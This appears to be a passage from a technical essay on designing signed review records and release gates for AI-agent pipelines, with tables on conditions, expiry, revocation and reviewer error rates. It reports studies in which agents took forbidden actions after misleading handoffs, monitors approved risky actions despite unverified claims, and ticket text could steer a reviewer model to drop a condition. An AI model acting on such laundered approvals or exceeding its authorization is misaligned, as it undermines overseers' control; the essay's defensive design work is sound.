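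Given a set of such handoffs, the third model chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of 128 runs. The rate fell to 0% when Sun and colleagues restored four pieces of information: an explicit instruction to stop, what had to happen first, who could resolve the problem, and a safe alternative. The instruction to stop mattered most. In a related test, restoring it alone cut the rate of forbidden actions from 81.2% to 0%, while restoring only the prerequisite left it at 73.4%.

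The zeros partly follow from the design, because the third model had instructions to obey explicit blockers and to treat caveats as non-binding. But many real agents probably work on similar instructions, so it makes sense to include all four parts. In the record, HOLD is the instruction to stop, and each condition supplies the other three:

| Condition | How the gate tests it | Who can resolve a failure | Safe alternative |
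|---|---|---|---|
| The latest run of the required tests on this revision succeeded | It asks the build service | The coding agent, with a new patch | Keep the current version |
| The support desk's guidance contains the advice about certificate checks | It searches the guidance itself, ignoring any links in the ticket | The support desk | Help the customer install a valid certificate |
| A security engineer has approved this digest | It looks for an approval from an account that no agent can use | The security team | Keep the current version |

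The service that signs the record should add the conditions, choosing them from the policy based on which files the patch changes. If the reviewer model wrote them, text in the ticket could cause it to leave one out. The last two conditions would apply to every patch that changes the certificate check.

### Expiry and revocation

A verdict can become outdated before anyone acts on it. In Salfeld-Nebgen's design, the services that check the tests, the code review and the security scan each sign a statement that applies to one deployment request and has an expiry time. The deployment fails if any statement is missing, expired or meant for another request. Salfeld-Nebgen points out that an expiry time limits the risk that the facts have changed but doesn't eliminate it, and recommends a second check, just before the action, of facts that can change abruptly.

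The digest of the reviewed revision will never change, but the support desk could withdraw its advice at any time, so the gate should test all three conditions immediately before publishing. The seven-day limit is for slower developments, such as someone discovering a weakness in the reviewer. When a sign-off expires, the company should run a new review and not just move the date forward, as Wasmtime's maintainers did.

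The company may also need to withdraw a sign-off early. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists reasons to revoke an agent's authority, including leaked credentials, poisoned memory, a detected injection, and a change of prompt or model. Most of these are also reasons to revoke a sign-off. A change of model is an exception, because installing a new reviewer doesn't make the old one's verdicts wrong. But if the company replaced the old reviewer because that reviewer was missing bad patches, it should revoke the old reviewer's sign-offs.

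Sending a revocation notice does not guarantee that the revocation takes effect. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested this with eight gateways, programs that decide whether an agent's call may reach a tool. Two receivers passed revocation notices on to four gateways each. When Liu and colleagues blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways, that receiver still accepted the notice, stored it and confirmed delivery, so the revocation appeared to the sender to have worked. But the four gateways behind that receiver allowed all 112 calls that reached them, out of 225 in total.

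The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in a repeat on separate machines. The 49.8% share of calls allowed resulted from how Liu and colleagues divided the calls, so it doesn't indicate how often revocation fails in practice. The same fault affected a live agent. After the revocation, the gateways allowed 344 of its calls, and 145 changes took effect.

The release gate can contact the revocation address just before it publishes the patch, so that it doesn't depend on notices. It should hold the patch unless it gets a fresh, signed answer that the sign-off is still valid. An outage will then delay releases instead of letting a withdrawn patch through, although an attacker who can block the address can also delay urgent fixes. The company also needs a way to send a corrected version to customers who already have the patch.

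### Rules for relying on a sign-off

Suppose a sign-off covers an item with digest d, a set of properties P and a set of uses W, and expires at time e. Let R be the properties that the company requires for use u. The gate may accept item x for that use at time t only if all of these hold:

digest(x) = d

R ⊆ P

u ∈ W

t < e

Every condition is true, and nobody has revoked the sign-off, at time t.

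The company chooses R, which is the relying party's own policy that the original pipeline lacked.

A pass on one property doesn't raise the label of the whole item. If the gate finds the advice in the support desk's guidance, it may treat the claim about the advice as trusted, but the patch stays U. A program may approve a whole item only if its checks cover the whole item. The code-checking bot in WordPress VIP's *Auto approvals* (2021) follows this rule. It can automatically approve a change whose PHP edits are all non-functional, such as changes to white space, but only if everything else in the change also falls into an approved category.

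Any change to an item, however small, requires a new sign-off. A reviewer may examine only what changed, as cargo-vet's auditors do, but must then issue a new record for the new digest.

If an agent shortens the sign-off record to "reviewed and approved", the company's software must still apply the original conditions, permitted use and expiry date. Ordinary software should therefore pass on the original record separately from the agent's summary, as with the status field in Hu's experiments.

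If a condition fails or can't be tested, the patch is not approved, but it still helps to record why. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) distinguishes "indeterminate" (the evidence is incomplete), "contested" (the evidence contradicts the expected values) and "expired". The gate should hold the patch in all three cases. If the evidence is contested, the gate should also alert a person, because someone may have tampered with the system.

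If a field is missing from the sign-off, the reviewer has made no claim about it. The gate must not treat a missing error rate as a low one, or a missing "not examined" field as evidence that the reviewer examined everything.

A gate can also combine two sign-offs on the same digest, accepting the item if together they cover every required property (R ⊆ P₁ ∪ P₂). But it may allow only uses that both permit, under the conditions of both and until the earlier expiry date. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) similarly lets an agent that delegates a task pass on only actions it is allowed to take itself, and the new permission may not outlast its own. A second sign-off on the same property adds little if the reviewers tend to make the same errors.

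### Three decisions by the release agent

The release agent submits the patch in each of these cases:

| Check | All conditions met | Patch changed after review | Only the triage summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digest matches the sign-off | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tests succeeded on this revision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The support desk's guidance contains the advice | Yes | Yes | No |
| A security engineer approved this digest | Yes | No, only the earlier one | No |
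| Sign-off is unexpired and unrevoked | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decision | Release | Hold for a new review | Hold and ask the support desk |

When all conditions are met, the gate publishes the patch. The sign-off shows that the patch matches the ticket, that the support desk gives this advice and that an engineer accepted this exact change, but it doesn't prove that skipping the certificate check is safe. If the release causes harm, investigators can start with the advice and the engineer's decision. The patch also keeps its label, so another agent isn't allowed to treat it as trusted code for a second product.

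In the second case, the coding agent fixed the formatting after the review. The fix is probably harmless, but the gate holds the patch because it doesn't check whether a change is harmless. The reviewer checks the difference and signs a new record, which lists the first one as evidence and inherits its limits. The security engineer also has to approve the new digest. This is tedious for a formatting fix, so the company should format patches automatically before the review.

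In the third case, the support desk has verified the advice, according to the ticket, and the reviewer passes the patch because it meets the ticket's requirements. Under the old rule, "ship if approved", every customer would have received the patch. Now the gate searches the desk's guidance, finds no such advice and holds the patch. It would still hold the patch if a second model approved it based on the same ticket, because no condition depends on the number of approvals.

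If the search had timed out, the gate would also have held the patch, but the next step would have been to repeat the search. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in Auto-review, which tells the main agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe.

### Relying parties may read only the pass

There is good evidence for this objection. OpenAI found that "a sizable minority" of users in its internal traffic allow every command that begins with "python". It also reports that users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, because they lack expertise or are tired of reviewing.

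Models can fail to act on a caveat in their input. Hu added the tag "UNVERIFIED, requester-reported" to the end of notes that had lost their "unverified" status in an agent pipeline. On 15 notes for each of three monitors, this cut approval of risky actions by 15 to 27 percentage points. The monitors still approved 41–69% of them, compared with at most 8% when given the original claim marked as unverified. Placing the tag next to the claim seemed to work better, but only four of the 15 notes still contained a claim to tag.

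Telling the agent that reads a handoff to check for authorisation can help. When Sun and colleagues did this, the rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%. But the handoffs were as misleading as before, so an agent without that instruction could still have acted on them.

A company therefore shouldn't rely on a model to read the record correctly. In the example, the release agent may act on the word "reviewed" alone and try to publish, but the gate checks the fields and holds the credentials. The gate controls only the actions that go through it. If another agent stores "the certificate patch was approved" in its memory, the gate can't stop it from using that note in a decision the company didn't think to control.

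### Reviewers cannot state their own error rates

A separate team measures how often the reviewer model is wrong, and the signing service copies that error rate into the record instead of using the model's own estimate. It is harder to tell whether a rate measured on one test set applies to other patches.

Kadaboina's pilot suggests that it often may not, because the same three Claude models raised far more false alarms on one collection of problems than on the other. The results also depended on how many of the three models had to object:

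| Models that had to flag a program | Faulty programs caught | Reference solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 88% | 10% |
| At least two | 98% | 27% |
| Any one | 99% | 54% |

An error rate depends on the reviewer, its decision rule and the test set. If any of them changes, the company needs to measure the rate again.

The record gives counts because a percentage doesn't show how many cases were tested. The Claude models caught all 40 faulty programs in one collection, and Kadaboina reports a 95% confidence interval from 100% to 100%. That interval comes from resampling the results, and resampling 40 successes always gives 40 successes. If a reviewer misses a share m of faulty programs, it has a (1 − m)⁴⁰ chance of catching all 40. That chance is still 5% when m is about 7%, so the result doesn't rule out a miss rate of about 7%.

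In the example record, the reviewer passed 40 of 200 bad patches, a miss rate of 20% with a 95% interval of roughly 15% to 26%. If 2% of incoming patches are bad, between 0.3% and 0.6% of the passed ones will be bad, so the sampling uncertainty is tolerable. A different kind of patch could matter more. If the reviewer missed 60% of bad patches in security code, for example, about 1.3% of the patches it passed there would be bad.

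Kadaboina also disguised 30 faulty programs in five ways, for example by adding misleading documentation. The reviewers still caught 93–97% of them, missing one or two per disguise. But the disguises were ready-made, and an attacker who can study the reviewer would probably do better.

According to Zhao, evaluation records can't establish whether a result transfers to a new deployment or data source. The error rate is still useful for rejecting a poor reviewer or comparing two reviewers on the same test set. The gate shouldn't use it as the probability that a particular patch is bad. For patches to the certificate check, the gate relies on the other conditions anyway.

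### Detailed records are costly

Signing and checking a record takes little time. Liu and Yu ran their two-signature design on cloud servers in three data-centre zones. Across 1,000 delegation paths, issuing the evidence took an average of 3.7 milliseconds and checking it took 5.0. These figures exclude the time added by encrypted connections and a managed key service, but even several times the delay would be negligible compared with the time a model takes to do a review.

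Measuring the error rate costs more. The October test set needs 2,200 reviews, and the company has to repeat them whenever it changes the model or its instructions. At the typical price of a default-level Copilot review, each repeat would cost between $550 and $11,000. Someone also has to write the 200 bad patches and replace them as they become outdated.

People's time may be the largest expense. If 200 of 10,000 patches touch the certificate check and each takes a security engineer 15 minutes, that condition adds 50 hours of work. The company could spare an engineer's time for certificate checks but not for every patch. Salfeld-Nebgen similarly concludes that collecting several attestations suits high-stakes actions and may be excessive for routine ones.

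The company can use a short record for routine changes. A spelling correction in the documentation may need only the digest, the property, the reviewer and an expiry date. A missing field certifies nothing, so the short record can't be accepted in place of a full one, provided that the gate requires a full record for risky files.

Keeping more evidence also reduces privacy. Brömme warns that recording more can create problems with retention and deletion. The record contains only a digest of the ticket, but an auditor can't use that digest unless the company keeps the ticket, including whatever the customer wrote about their network.

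### A signed record may invite more trust than it deserves

People could give the longer record proposed here more credit than it deserves. Some reporters credited TanStack's malicious packages with a higher SLSA level than they had, and most of Hu's monitors accepted the word "VERIFIED" without any evidence behind it.

A sign-off should include what each entry can't establish. Brömme pairs every type of evidence with its limits. A recorded approval, for example, doesn't show that the approver understood all the consequences. Wang (2026) found in *Approval Laundering* that binding an approval to recorded fields doesn't cover side effects outside those fields.

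Zhao's worksheet has a row for matters that are "out of reach" even when every record is present. For the patch, the company could enter "whether the support desk's advice is sound" and "whether the engineer understood the risk". The row would help an auditor, but people who skip the conditions will probably skip it too.

The company can also test whether its sign-offs deserve the trust they get by having engineers thoroughly examine a random sample of released patches, without seeing the original verdicts. At the example's error rates, about 0.43% of passed patches should be bad, as calculated earlier. To show with 95% confidence that the true share is no higher, the engineers would have to examine about 700 released patches and find nothing wrong. A smaller sample could still reveal a reviewer that performs much worse than its record suggests. If 5% of released patches were bad, a sample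 of 60 would include at least one bad patch about 95% of the time.
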